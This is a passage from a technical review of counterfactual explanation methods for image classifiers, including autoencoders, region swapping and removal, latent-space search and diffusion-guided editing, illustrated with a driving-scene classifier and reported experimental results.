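|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Autoencoder that ignores the original image | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

A program that does nothing gets perfect scores on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes from the same example that the tests cannot rank two models unless one scores better on all three. Small errors also add up, and after ten requests to change nothing, the ordinary autoencoder's distance had grown from 6.0 to 17.4, leaving hardly anything of the original digit.

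On photographs of faces, Monteiro and colleagues could trade composition against effectiveness by changing how many of their model's 42 latent variables came from the original photograph. With all 42, the composition distance was 3.7 and the effectiveness for smiling was 0.85 out of 1. With only 8, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the distance rose to 20.9.

A more serious problem arises when features always occur together in the training data. When each digit had its own narrow range of colours, requests for a different digit also changed the colour, and the ordinary autoencoder's average colour error rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. Resampling the data to balance digits and colours reduced this only to 6.4%, because many combinations were missing. When 1% of the digits had random colours, resampling reduced the error to 2.3%. A road data set would have the same gap if every wet road in it also had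 droplets.

The classifier used to measure effectiveness can learn such shortcuts too. When the explanation is of a perception model, a network other than that model, or a person, has to measure effectiveness. Otherwise an adversarial pattern that fools the perception model would count as a successful edit.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes the three properties as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. A wrong causal model also has these properties, so passing tests for them does not show that the model is right. The tests also take the full list of requested features as given. A generator asked for "rain, dry road" that drew exactly that would pass all three, although rain would have wetted the road.

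### What images and labels cannot determine

A generator can match its training data perfectly and still produce the wrong counterfactual. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proved that images and their labels almost never determine what one of those images would have looked like with a different feature, and that knowing the correct causal graph does not solve the problem. The counterfactual is not identifiable, meaning that several causal models fit all the data equally well but produce different counterfactuals.

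Their example is the probability that a young man photographed without grey hair would have grey hair if he were old. In their data, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and the graph contains an arrow from age to hair colour. If we could see 100 people at both ages, 20 would have grey hair when young and 80 would not. When old, 40 would have grey hair, but the data do not show which 40.

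| Who is grey when old | Newly grey, out of 80 | Probability for the young man |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 who were already grey, and 20 others | 20 | 0.25 |
| 40% of each group | 32 | 0.40 |
| None of the 20 who were already grey, and 40 others | 40 | 0.50 |

All three rows fit the data and the graph, and the true answer can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. Without the graph it could even be 0, since a hidden factor might determine both age group and hair colour. If we also assume that nobody loses grey hair by ageing, only the first row remains and the answer is 0.25.

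Features without labels add further uncertainty. Pan and Bareinboim describe two models in which half of the people of each age smile. Changing a person's age never changes whether they smile in one model and always does in the other, but the photographs would look the same under both.

The same arithmetic applies to traffic scenes. Suppose the car ahead has its brake lights on in 20% of dry scenes and 40% of rainy ones, and rain alone accounts for the difference. For a dry photograph in which the lights are off, the probability that they would have been on in the rain is again between 0.25 and 0.5. An engineer doesn't need the exact value for that photograph if the classifier gives the same output for the rainy version with the lights on and with them off.

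Pan and Bareinboim propose a similar remedy. A user names the features that matter, and the generator only has to keep their probabilities within the range that the data and the graph allow. In one test with coloured digits, some images had a blue bar at the top, and larger digits were less likely to have one. Turning a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should keep the colour and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. Their method stayed within the permitted range in all four runs, unlike the three methods they compared it with.

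### Work since 2025

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives assumptions under which the data do determine the counterfactual image. For a single number such as brightness, the main assumption is that the change preserves rankings. If a digit is brighter than 30% of digits of its thickness, a thicker version of it would be brighter than 30% of digits of the new thickness. Whole images have no single ranking, so the researchers required the mechanism to turn random noise into images with the least total squared movement. Under further technical conditions, only one mechanism does this. The result is compatible with Pan and Bareinboim's proof because the assumptions restrict the form of the equations as well as the graph. But the data alone cannot show that the true mechanism has this form.

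A test of the theory used a problem with known answers. Given one point on an ellipse and its angle, a model had to produce the rest of the ellipse. The new model's average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method. Without the least-movement requirement, the new model's error was 2.30%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design.

For chest X-rays they had no true counterfactuals, so they used the tests of Monteiro and colleagues, and their models did substantially better than earlier ones. They warn that good scores on these tests are not evidence of causal validity. When they changed the disease, the version with the least-movement requirement did worse than the one without it. They think hidden common causes or a poor approximation may be responsible.

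Many newer methods use a large pretrained generator to edit a photograph. They run the generator backwards to find the noise that would have produced the photograph, then run it forwards with new features. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, argue that the backward step, which they call inversion, differs from abduction, the first step in Pearl's method. Abduction infers the unobserved factors of a stated causal model, whereas inversion only finds noise values that reproduce the picture, and nothing guarantees that these values correspond to anything in the scene.

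They therefore tested whether inversion helps by comparing it with a method that transforms the image directly. On brain scans, they asked for larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces at the centre of the brain. Both methods used the same generator. Perceptual distance measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

| Result on brain scans | With inversion | Without inversion |
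|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Perceptual distance after making and undoing the change | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Unstable outputs, out of 273 | 15 | 0 |

Inversion produced more of the requested change than the direct method but preserved less of the original. The pattern was similar for faces with one large pretrained generator. With a smaller generator that Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained themselves, the direct method was more effective for all four features with the same amount of computation, so the trade-off depends on the generator. The smaller generator also produced nearly the same face for many requests, whatever the original looked like. This failure did not show up in either the effectiveness score or the distance from the original.

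The older tests also do not always suit newer generators. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not report composition because the test is ill-defined for diffusion models with guidance, a technique that amplifies the requested features during image generation.

All of these experiments used digits, simple shapes, faces or medical scans, with a handful of labelled variables. A causal model of a street would need equations for weather, traffic, lighting and road surface, as well as their common causes, such as the time of day, which affects both the light and the number of cars. Programmers have already written many of these equations for simulators.

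For photographs, one could instead rely on what a large image generator has learned about rain. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability with 3,276 text prompts in groups of three. In each group, one prompt follows real-world laws, another changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the generator to work out the result. A generator that fails on the third kind may also need to be told what rain does to a street. An engineer would then have to mention the wet road, the reflections and the spray in the prompt, which amounts to writing out part of the causal graph by hand.

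## Laboratory methods: replacing regions, removing regions and searching a latent space

Every method for making a counterfactual image needs a source for the new content, and that source limits which changes the method can find. Before diffusion models became common, researchers copied the content from a second photograph, covered part of the picture with a plain fill, or used a smaller generator to redraw the picture.

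### Swapping regions between two photographs

In the crested auklet example, Goyal and colleagues took the new region from a second photograph, which the classifier labelled as a red-faced cormorant. They call this the distractor image. The swap takes place inside the network. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture, turns it into a coarse grid of cells, each with a list of numbers describing one part of the image. The bird classifier's grid had 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers in each. Write $F_q$ and $F_d$ for the grids of the query and distractor images. The edited grid is

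$$F^* = (1-a)\circ F_q + a\circ PF_d,$$

where $a$ is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for the rest, and $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells. The aim is to flip the output with as few replacements as possible. There are far too many combinations to try, so the search makes one swap at a time:

1. Put each of the 49 distractor cells into each of the 49 query positions, and compute the target class's score for all 2,401 trials.
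2. Keep the swap with the highest score.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the output flips.

On photographs of 200 bird species, flipping the prediction took an average of 7.4 swaps for a random target species and 5.3 for a similar one. The selected regions lay inside the bird's outline 97% of the time. When the distractor image was replaced with another of the same species, the search picked the same first location in the query image 78% of the time, compared with 42% when the replacement showed a different species. The location therefore depended more on the distractor's species than on the particular image.

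The swaps are hard to read as "this beak instead of that beak" because the two regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one failure, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The published bird examples also show only the first swap, which raises the target class's score but may not change the predicted class.

Goyal and colleagues pasted the regions together in pixels only as an illustration. They flipped the output by changing cells in the grid. A cell's numbers can also depend on pixels outside the region it represents, so the classifier might give the pasted picture a different output from the edited grid. The picture counts as a counterfactual image only if someone runs the classifier on it and the output flips.

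### Removing regions

*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) notes that images of the target class are not always available. Its method needs only the query image. It divides the image into segments, or groups of neighbouring pixels, and looks for a set of segments whose removal changes the predicted class when removing only part of the set would not. Such a set is close to what Yaacov and colleagues call a necessary explanation for a simulated crash.

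The search first removes each segment on its own. If this never changes the predicted class, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the original class's score the most and removes it together with each of the others in turn. It keeps extending the most promising combination until the predicted class changes. In a version with a chosen target class, the most promising combination is the one that gives the target class the highest score relative to the original class.

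One test photograph of a chihuahua was divided into 37 segments. Replacing two segments near the nose with the image's average colour changed the classifier's output to "French bulldog". Heat maps of the same photograph marked almost the same areas for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and even "tennis ball", so they did not show how the classifier distinguished the two breeds.

The search does not guarantee that every segment in the set is needed. Among the sets for 100 cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens found two with an unneeded segment and confirmed that 96 had none. The other two were too large to check within 15 seconds. Even when every segment in a set is needed, a different, smaller set might also have worked.

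They also ran the search on 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target. It reached that class within 15 seconds for 86% of them. When the classifier had mistaken a beacon for a missile, the decisive segments showed clouds that looked like an exhaust plume. Many of the photographs for which the search failed showed a computer mouse on a desk, which the classifier had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". In one of these, removing everything except the mouse made the network output "fly".

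Removing regions cannot add anything to a scene. If covering the traffic light in the red-light photograph changed the output to "move forward", an engineer would learn that the light mattered, but not whether a green light would have had the same effect.

### What to put in the gap

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a segment means filling it with other values. Vermeire and Martens note that a black fill has little effect in a dark picture, and that blurring erases details but leaves shapes. For the chihuahua, the nose remained part of the explanation with several fills, but in larger experiments the choice of fill could matter a great deal.

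Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still named the species correctly. One of their methods for filling the covered area used an inpainter, a generator that completes the missing part of a picture from what surrounds it.

| Fill in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
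|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The bird's outline was still visible with every fill except the inpainted background. Noise lowered the accuracy most, but it isn't necessarily the best fill, because a strange pattern can lower a score by itself. In a photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced the score for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background and leaving the car in view reduced it to 0.003. The unnatural grey shapes probably disrupted the classifier. Otherwise, the second result would mean that the classifier recognizes freight cars almost entirely by their background.

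Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found the same problem across a large set of photographs. As they blacked out small squares, a standard convolutional network increasingly output "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its output soon flipped even when they blacked out the least important squares first. They then tested LIME, which covers random combinations of segments and scores each segment by its effect on the output. With eight different fill colours, the explanations of the same picture agreed hardly more than random ones. When removing a set of segments flips the output, the fill may therefore be the cause, and another colour might have led to a different set.

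Vision transformers avoid the problem because they process an image as a collection of patches, so one can leave some out. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, a vision transformer kept its original output even with large parts of the image missing. Retraining the convolutional network on partly covered images also helped, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network, not the original, as with adversarial training.

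When the classifier cannot be changed, the remedy is inpainting. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argued in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* for filling gaps with content that is plausible given the rest of the picture. But the result then depends partly on the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter produced believable scenery when it replaced a bird, but it painted feathers and beaks when it replaced the background. At a junction, an inpainter might replace a red traffic light with another red light, because junctions usually have one. The classifier's output would stay at "stop", and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the light had no influence.

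### Searching a latent space

A latent search can change anything its generator can render. An encoder first turns the query image into a code. The search then changes the code along the gradient of the classifier's score, decodes it into an image, and runs the classifier on that image, repeating these steps until the output flips. Jacob et al. and Zemni et al. later adapted this approach to street scenes.

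The search result depends on what each number in the code controls. In an invented example, one number, $g$, sets how green the traffic light is, and another, $b$, sets how far the brake lights ahead have dimmed. Both range from 0 to 1 and start at 0. The classifier outputs "move forward" when $3g + b - 2$ is positive. The search is designed to keep the total change to the code small.

| Code | Cheapest flip | Result |
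|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ sets the light, $z_2$ the brake lights | raise $z_1$ just above 0.67 | only the light changes |
| $z_1$ changes both, $z_2$ only the brake lights | raise $z_1$ just above 0.5 | both change |

In the second code, raising $z_1$ by 0.67 and lowering $z_2$ by the same amount changes only the light. But this requires a total change of 1.33 instead of 0.5, so the search changes both features. The classifier is the same in both rows.

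Progressive Exaggeration, the method of Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, replaces the search for each image with training. The generator $G$ receives the code $E(x)$ of an image and a requested change $\delta$ in the classifier's score. Training pushes it towards three goals:

- The new image should look real to a second network.
- The classifier's score for it should be close to $f(x)+\delta$.
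- Requesting no change, or undoing an earlier change, should return the original.

A user can then raise the score in steps and watch the picture change. On chest X-rays, the heart grew as the score for an enlarged heart rose, which matches the medical definition. However, the generator lost fine details such as the shape of the collarbones, so it could not have shown whether the classifier used them. *DISSECT* (2021) also notes that the method finds only one way to change a classifier's output.

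Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) designed DiVE to find several. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, they complain that most methods explain a smile classifier by adding a smile, which tells an engineer nothing about its faults. They call such explanations trivial. DiVE uses a disentangled code, in which each number should control a separate feature, like the first code in the example. It searches for $n$ changes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ to the code at once by minimizing

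$$\sum_i L_{\text{flip}}(\varepsilon_i) + \lambda\sum_i\big(\|x-x_i\|_1 + \gamma\|\varepsilon_i\|_1\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{div}},$$

where $x_i$ is the picture decoded from the $i$-th changed code. The first two terms are the loss and distance of the standard objective, except that the distance also keeps the number of changed features low. The third penalizes changes that point in similar directions.

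One variant also measures how strongly each number in the code influences the classifier, using the average squared gradient of the log-probability of its output. In the example with the first code, the light would count nine times as much as the brake lights. The variant ranks the numbers by influence and splits the ranking into blocks. Each explanation may change only one block, so most explanations cannot change the most influential numbers, which usually control the feature that the classifier is supposed to detect. Another variant groups numbers that jointly affect the output.

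The researchers compared the methods on a classifier that labels faces as young or not. They counted an explanation as non-trivial if the classifier's output flipped but a separate face-recognition network detected no change in age.

| Method | Non-trivial explanations |
|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% |
| Earlier latent search, ordinary code | 18.6% |
| Earlier latent search, disentangled code | 34.6% |
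| DiVE | 43.5% |
| DiVE, blocks by influence | 43.0% |
| DiVE, grouped numbers | 51.1% |

Changing only the code nearly doubled the share for the earlier search. Splitting the code by influence did not help in this test, but grouping did. A weakness of the count is that a face with imperceptible noise that flipped the output would also pass as non-trivial.

Neither method shows everything a classifier relies on. Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on data in which all the smiling faces were male. Progressive Exaggeration changed the apparent gender in 12% of images when adding a smile and in 35% when removing one. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated from the classifier's actual bias that the shares should have been 75% and 67%. DiVE changed the apparent gender in 22% and 36%. An engineer who saw gender stay the same in most of these images could easily have missed the bias. Rodríguez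 and colleagues concede that even a perfectly disentangled code could leave some biases undiscovered.

### Reflecting the image in the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues object that methods with an external encoder and generator neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. This is too strong, because DiVE follows the classifier's gradient and Progressive Exaggeration trains on its output. But the objection does apply to how these methods select changes. In the traffic-light example, with the same classifier, the latent code determined whether the brake lights changed.

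The Mirror-CFE method starts from the features that the classifier computes just before its last layer. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) had earlier edited the classifier's features too. Its method changed those that would be unusual for the target class to their expected values, then used a generator to turn the result into an image. Mirror-CFE instead treats the decision boundary as a mirror.

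The last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in this feature space. Let $h_q$ be the query image's features, $w$ the target class's weights minus the original class's, and $b$ the matching difference in constants. Reflection across the boundary follows the line

$$h_k = h_q - 2k\,\frac{w\cdot h_q+b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

At $k=0.5$ the point reaches the boundary by the shortest route. This is the same step as the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's decision, but made in features instead of pixels. At $k=1$ the point has been reflected across the boundary, and the two classes have exchanged scores. If the classifier gave the original class 90% and the target 10%, the target gets 50% at $k=0.5$, about 61% at $k=0.6$ and 90% at $k=1$. A trained network then maps each point to a picture, so a user can watch the image change as the point moves to the boundary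 and past it.

The line depends only on the classifier, but the pictures also depend on the mapping network. A classifier discards much of the detail in an image, so many different images can have nearly the same features, and the mapping network has to produce just one. Like an external generator, it is trained to produce pictures that look real and resemble the originals.

The first version produced blurry pictures on larger images. Chowdhury and colleagues then added connections that carry detail from the classifier's earlier layers directly to the mapping network, and a module that edits this detail to fit $h_k$. Without the editing step, face photographs barely changed and only 3% reached the target class, so the reflected features alone were not enough to control the picture.

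To measure faithfulness, the researchers ran the generated pictures through the classifier again. On three data sets, its confidence differed from the planned value by only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average. But the mapping network had been trained to match the same classifier, and adversarial noise could also pass this test. The researchers judged the first picture past the boundary to be adversarial in most of the clothing examples they show and in their blood-cell example. Yet across both data sets, 99% of such pictures kept the target class after blurring, which was meant to expose adversarial noise.

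Mirror-CFE therefore resolves the objection for the direction of the change, but not for its appearance. For the red-light photograph, the reflection would determine how the features have to move, but the mapping network would still influence whether the picture showed a green light, an empty lane or no visible change. Training the mapping network several times from different starting points would show whether the visible change stays the same. The method also relies on a type of averaging layer that few vision transformers have.

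## Laboratory methods: searching with diffusion models

The generators in the previous section compress a picture into a short code, which can lose fine details. Diffusion models do not need such a code. To edit the red-light photograph, a method adds enough random noise to obscure the colour of the light but leave the layout of the junction recognizable. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and at each step the method nudges the picture towards the classification "move forward".

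### Steering the removal of noise

To add the noise, the method multiplies each pixel value of the query image $x_q$ by a signal factor $a_t$, then adds random noise $\epsilon$ multiplied by a noise factor $b_t$:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_q + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

The step number $t$ indicates how noisy the picture is, from clean at $t=0$ to almost pure noise at the highest step. The diffusion model has learned from many training photographs to predict the noise in such a picture. Its prediction gives a mean $\mu_t$ for the slightly cleaner picture at the next step, and a variance $\Sigma_t$ describes how much that picture may vary at random. Repeated random draws without steering produce a realistic photograph that resembles the query image but need not belong to the target class.

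Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiME that shifts the mean before each draw:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu_t - \Sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\lambda_c\,\ell(f(\hat{x}_0), y') + \lambda_p\,d(x_q, \hat{x}_0)\big],\; \Sigma_t\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(m, S)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $S$, and $\hat{x}_0$ is an estimate of the picture without noise. The square brackets contain the two terms of the standard objective for counterfactual explanations, each with its own weight. The gradient of the first term moves the picture towards the target class, and the gradient of the second moves it back towards the query image. $\Sigma_t$ multiplies both gradients, so they have more influence at steps where the model adds more random noise.

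### Estimating the clean image

The classifier scores the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ instead of the noisy picture $x_t$ because it was trained on clean photographs. Its scores for noisy pictures, and the gradients of those scores, mean little. Earlier work on guided diffusion used classifiers trained on noisy pictures, but these cannot replace the classifier that an engineer wants to explain.

The quickest way to estimate the clean picture is to solve the noise equation for it, using the predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ in place of the true noise:

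$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{a_t}.$$

Suppose the signal factor is 0.8 and the noise factor 0.6, and one pixel has a noisy value of 0.5 and a predicted noise of −0.2. The estimate is then $(0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2)/0.8 = 0.775$.

If the predicted noise is off by 0.1, this estimate is off by 0.075. With much more noise, say a signal factor of 0.1 and a noise factor of 0.995, the same error shifts the estimate by almost 1, which is half the range if pixel values run from −1 to 1. The estimate is also an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. If the traffic light could be either red or green, the formula returns a blend of the two, and the classifier scores that blend.

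### DiME, DVCE and ACE

DiME avoids the blurry estimate by fully denoising the picture at every step, without guidance, and giving the result to the classifier. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) points out that this puts a whole diffusion run inside each step of another. DiME starts from step 60 of 200, so it needs 60 outer steps and 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770 inner ones, or 1,830 in total. If the classifier's output has not flipped by the end, DiME raises the weight on the classification loss and starts again, up to two more times.

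Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through all the inner steps, which takes too much memory. DiME instead computes the gradient at the finished picture and divides it by $a_t$. The classifier therefore receives a noise-free picture, but the gradient used to update the noisy picture is only approximate. Only the distance terms keep the edit local, so the background can change too.

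*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses the one-step formula in its method, DVCE, which needs only one run of 100 steps. DVCE also rescales the two gradients to equal length before weighting them, so the same weights work for different images and classifiers. As in DiME, only a distance term keeps the edit local.

When DVCE used the gradient of an ordinary classifier, it hardly changed the picture visibly, much as in an adversarial attack. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, adversarially robust classifier. DVCE follows the robust classifier's gradient if it lies within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient, and otherwise uses the nearest direction at that angle (*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, 2023). At 30°, a step of length 1 has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and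 a perpendicular component of 0.5 from the robust classifier.

Every such step still raises the explained classifier's score for the target class, to a first approximation. But the perpendicular component may account for much of what people see, since the explained classifier's own gradient produced so little visible change. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. The robust classifier thus influenced almost every step, and the paper concludes that the edits cannot be attributed to the explained classifier alone. An engineer using DVCE on a driving-action classifier would also need a robust classifier for the same actions.

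In ACE, the method from 2023 that filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, the search changes the pixels of the query image directly. Let $F_\tau(x)$ be the picture that results from adding $\tau$ steps of noise to $x$ and removing them again. ACE looks for

$$\arg\min_x\; \ell\big(f(F_\tau(x)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x_q).$$

For road photographs, Jeanneret and colleagues used 5 noise steps from a schedule of 100 and ran 50 rounds of attack, for a total of about 250 denoising steps. Each round takes a lot of memory because the gradient has to pass back through all 5 steps.

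Filtering also alters parts of the picture unrelated to the classifier's output, such as the hairstyle in a portrait when the target is a smile. ACE therefore marks the regions that changed most and runs the denoising again, at each step replacing everything outside those regions with the query image at the same noise level. The finished picture is identical to the query image outside those regions.

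### Four methods from 2026

Four methods published in 2026 make the search faster or confine the edit more tightly. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps DiME's objective and starting point but replaces the inner runs with the one-step formula. On its own, this change flipped only 55% of outputs in a test on smiles and produced poor pictures. Multiplying the gradients by 8 flipped every output but left visible artefacts.

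The artefacts largely disappeared when the researchers added two masks, which MaskDiME recomputes at every step from the classifier's gradient. One mask allows only the pixels with the largest gradients to change in the noisy picture. For road photographs it covers the top 10%, about 13,000 of 131,072 pixels, plus a small margin. A smaller mask inside it limits what changes in the clean estimate given to the classifier. The masks can move as the edit progresses, whereas ACE's mask stays fixed during the second run.

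*FiRe* argues that methods that denoise step by step have too much freedom at the start, when heavy noise lets edits spread across the picture, and too little at the end. Its search instead stays at one noise level, a mixture of 60% picture and 40% noise, and adjusts the noisy picture up to 15 times. It uses a newer type of generator that predicts a clean picture in one step, without the blurry averages that the older formula produces.

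FiRe uses one mask to keep every region selected so far open to further change, so that a half-finished edit is not undone when the gradient moves elsewhere. A second mask, with soft edges, controls which changes appear in the clean picture. The search stops once the target class scores 0.85. In the earlier example with invented numbers, stopping early makes it less likely that the search also turns off the brake lights after the green light has already flipped the output.

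The method of Oueslati and colleagues, C-VCE, gets its direction from the generator itself. They trained a diffusion model that also recognizes named concepts in the picture, such as "smiling", and lets a user overwrite them. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the new concepts and once with those it recognizes in the picture, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. With $M$ equal to 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere, the noise it removes is

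$$\hat{\epsilon} = M \circ \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{concept}} + (1-M)\circ\frac{x_t - a_t\,x_q}{b_t}.$$

The fraction is the noise that would turn the query image into the current noisy picture. Removing this noise leads back to the query image, so the region outside the mask stays close to it. The mask comes from a classifier's gradient, but the generator determines what a smile looks like. If the new picture flips a separate classifier's output, that classifier responds to the generator's version of the concept.

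*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also works on a compressed version of the picture. Its generator predicts a direction from the current noisy code towards a realistic picture. The classifier's gradient often points partly against this direction. When it does, CLEAR splits the gradient into an opposing part and a perpendicular part, and weakens only the opposing part. The larger the opposing part is relative to the whole gradient, the more CLEAR weakens it, and above one half CLEAR removes it completely. For example, if the gradient has length 1 and its opposing part has length 0.25, CLEAR halves that part to 0.125.

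CLEAR uses a heat map of the classifier's internal features to create a mask of where it may edit, and copies all other pixels from the query image. This guarantees an unchanged background, but, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the mask covers the right region. Masks based on gradients have the same limitation, because a large gradient marks where small pixel changes most affect the output, which may not be where a meaningful change would matter. If the mask leaves out the brake lights of the car ahead, the edited image cannot show whether they affect the output.

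| Method | What the search changes | What keeps the edit local | Access to the classifier | Generator steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | noisy picture | distance terms | gradients | 1,830 per attempt |
| DVCE | noisy picture | distance term | gradients, plus a robust classifier | 100 |
| ACE | pixels of the query image | mask from the first result | gradients | about 250, plus the second run |
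| MaskDiME | noisy picture | two moving masks | gradients | 60 per attempt |
| FiRe | noisy picture at one noise level | growing mask and soft mask | gradients | up to 15 |
| C-VCE | compressed noisy picture | moving mask, pull towards the query | gradients, for the mask | 200, two predictions each |
| CLEAR | compressed noisy picture | moving mask, copied pixels | gradients and internal features | 20 |

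The steps differ in how much computation they take, but their number explains much of the difference in speed. DiME needs about 30 times as many steps as MaskDiME, and Guo and colleagues measured MaskDiME as just over 30 times faster. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) timed DiME and ACE at about 0.01 face pictures per second on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would take more than 11 days.

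FiRe took 6.4 minutes to explain 1,000 small face pictures, about a third of MaskDiME's time. However, it requires a new generator for each data set, and training one for these faces took 20.4 hours on four GPUs. If an engineer could reuse an existing generator with MaskDiME, FiRe would save elapsed time only after nearly 100,000 pictures. CLEAR uses generators that others have trained and published. On larger face pictures, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

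### Black-box search with a text-guided editor

All seven methods need gradients, so they cannot explain a classifier whose supplier reveals only its outputs. A black-box method tries out edits and observes how the output changes. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, do this with an image editor that follows text instructions:

1. List the labelled objects in the query image, and find a real photograph from the target class with the most similar list.
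2. Compute the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Replacing an object costs less if the two words are close together in a dictionary of related concepts.
3. Choose one edit, mark the region it affects, and let a diffusion model repaint that region.
4. Run the classifier. If the output has not flipped, continue with the next edit.

A vision-language model can choose the next edit from the current picture, or the edits can be ordered by their importance across the whole data set. V-CECE needs no training and uses only the classifier's predicted class. Planning and painting each edit takes several large models, and DenseNet, a convolutional driving classifier, needed about five edits per photograph.

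V-CECE names each edit, such as "remove the car", so people don't have to guess what a patch of changed pixels represents. In one photograph labelled "stop", it first removed the car blocking the way. After this single edit, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images, changed their answer to "move". DenseNet changed its output only after six edits, when the pavement and a building had also disappeared and a halo had appeared. Spanos and colleagues conclude from such cases that DenseNet does not classify scenes by concepts that people use.

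The limited vocabulary is another possible explanation. If the labels include "traffic light" but not its colour, the editor can delete the light but cannot turn it green, although that edit changed the predicted class of the red-light photograph. Edits to glare, a wet road surface and traces of image compression are missing for the same reason. Spanos and colleagues state that applying all the edits guarantees a change in the predicted class. That guarantee holds for the real photograph that supplied the second list, but not for the edited picture. With DenseNet, 11% to 15% of searches reached the end of the list without changing the predicted class, so the classifier must have used something that the list left out or the editor failed to reproduce.

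An earlier black-box method, TIME, avoids a fixed word list by learning its own text codes for the differences between classes. Spanos and colleagues object that its edits are hard to interpret. Bender and Morik use directions in the internal features of a large pretrained image model instead of words. They fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, move the features along one direction until this reverses the linear model's score, and use a diffusion model to turn the result into an image. The method produced about 12 face images per second, but only 42% of them flipped the predictions of both the original classifier and a separately trained copy. Testing on the copy is meant to exclude adversarial noise.

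### The generator's habits

A diffusion model produces some edits more readily than others because of what it saw in training. Augustin and colleagues treat the classifier and the distance as factors that multiply the generator's own probabilities. Ideally, a guided search would then produce pictures with probability

$$p(x \mid y', x_q) \;\propto\; p_G(x)\; p_f(y' \mid x)\; e^{-\lambda d(x_q,\,x)},$$

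where $p_G$ is the generator's probability for a picture and $p_f$ the classifier's score for the target class. Suppose that a driving-action classifier ignores brake lights completely and gives "move forward" a score of 0.9 whenever the light is green. In the generator's training photographs, green lights with released brakes are 20 times as common as green lights with brake lights on.

| Edit to the red-light photograph | Generator's relative probability | Classifier's score | Product |
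|---|---|---|---|
| Light turned green | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Light green, brake lights off | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |

Without the distance term, 95% of these counterfactual images would show the brake lights turned off, and an engineer might conclude that the classifier responds to the brake lights. The distance term favours the smaller edit, but that edit would become the more common one only if the term penalized the additional change by more than $\ln 20$, or about 3.

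Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in the training data. C-VCE mostly left the faces unchanged and flipped the classifier's output in 1.3% of cases. A version of DVCE that works on compressed pictures added facial hair with visible artefacts and flipped the output in 74.8% of cases. Someone who saw only C-VCE's pictures might think that the classifier would not respond to a beard on these faces. The DVCE pictures suggest that it might, although the artefacts could have caused some of the flips.

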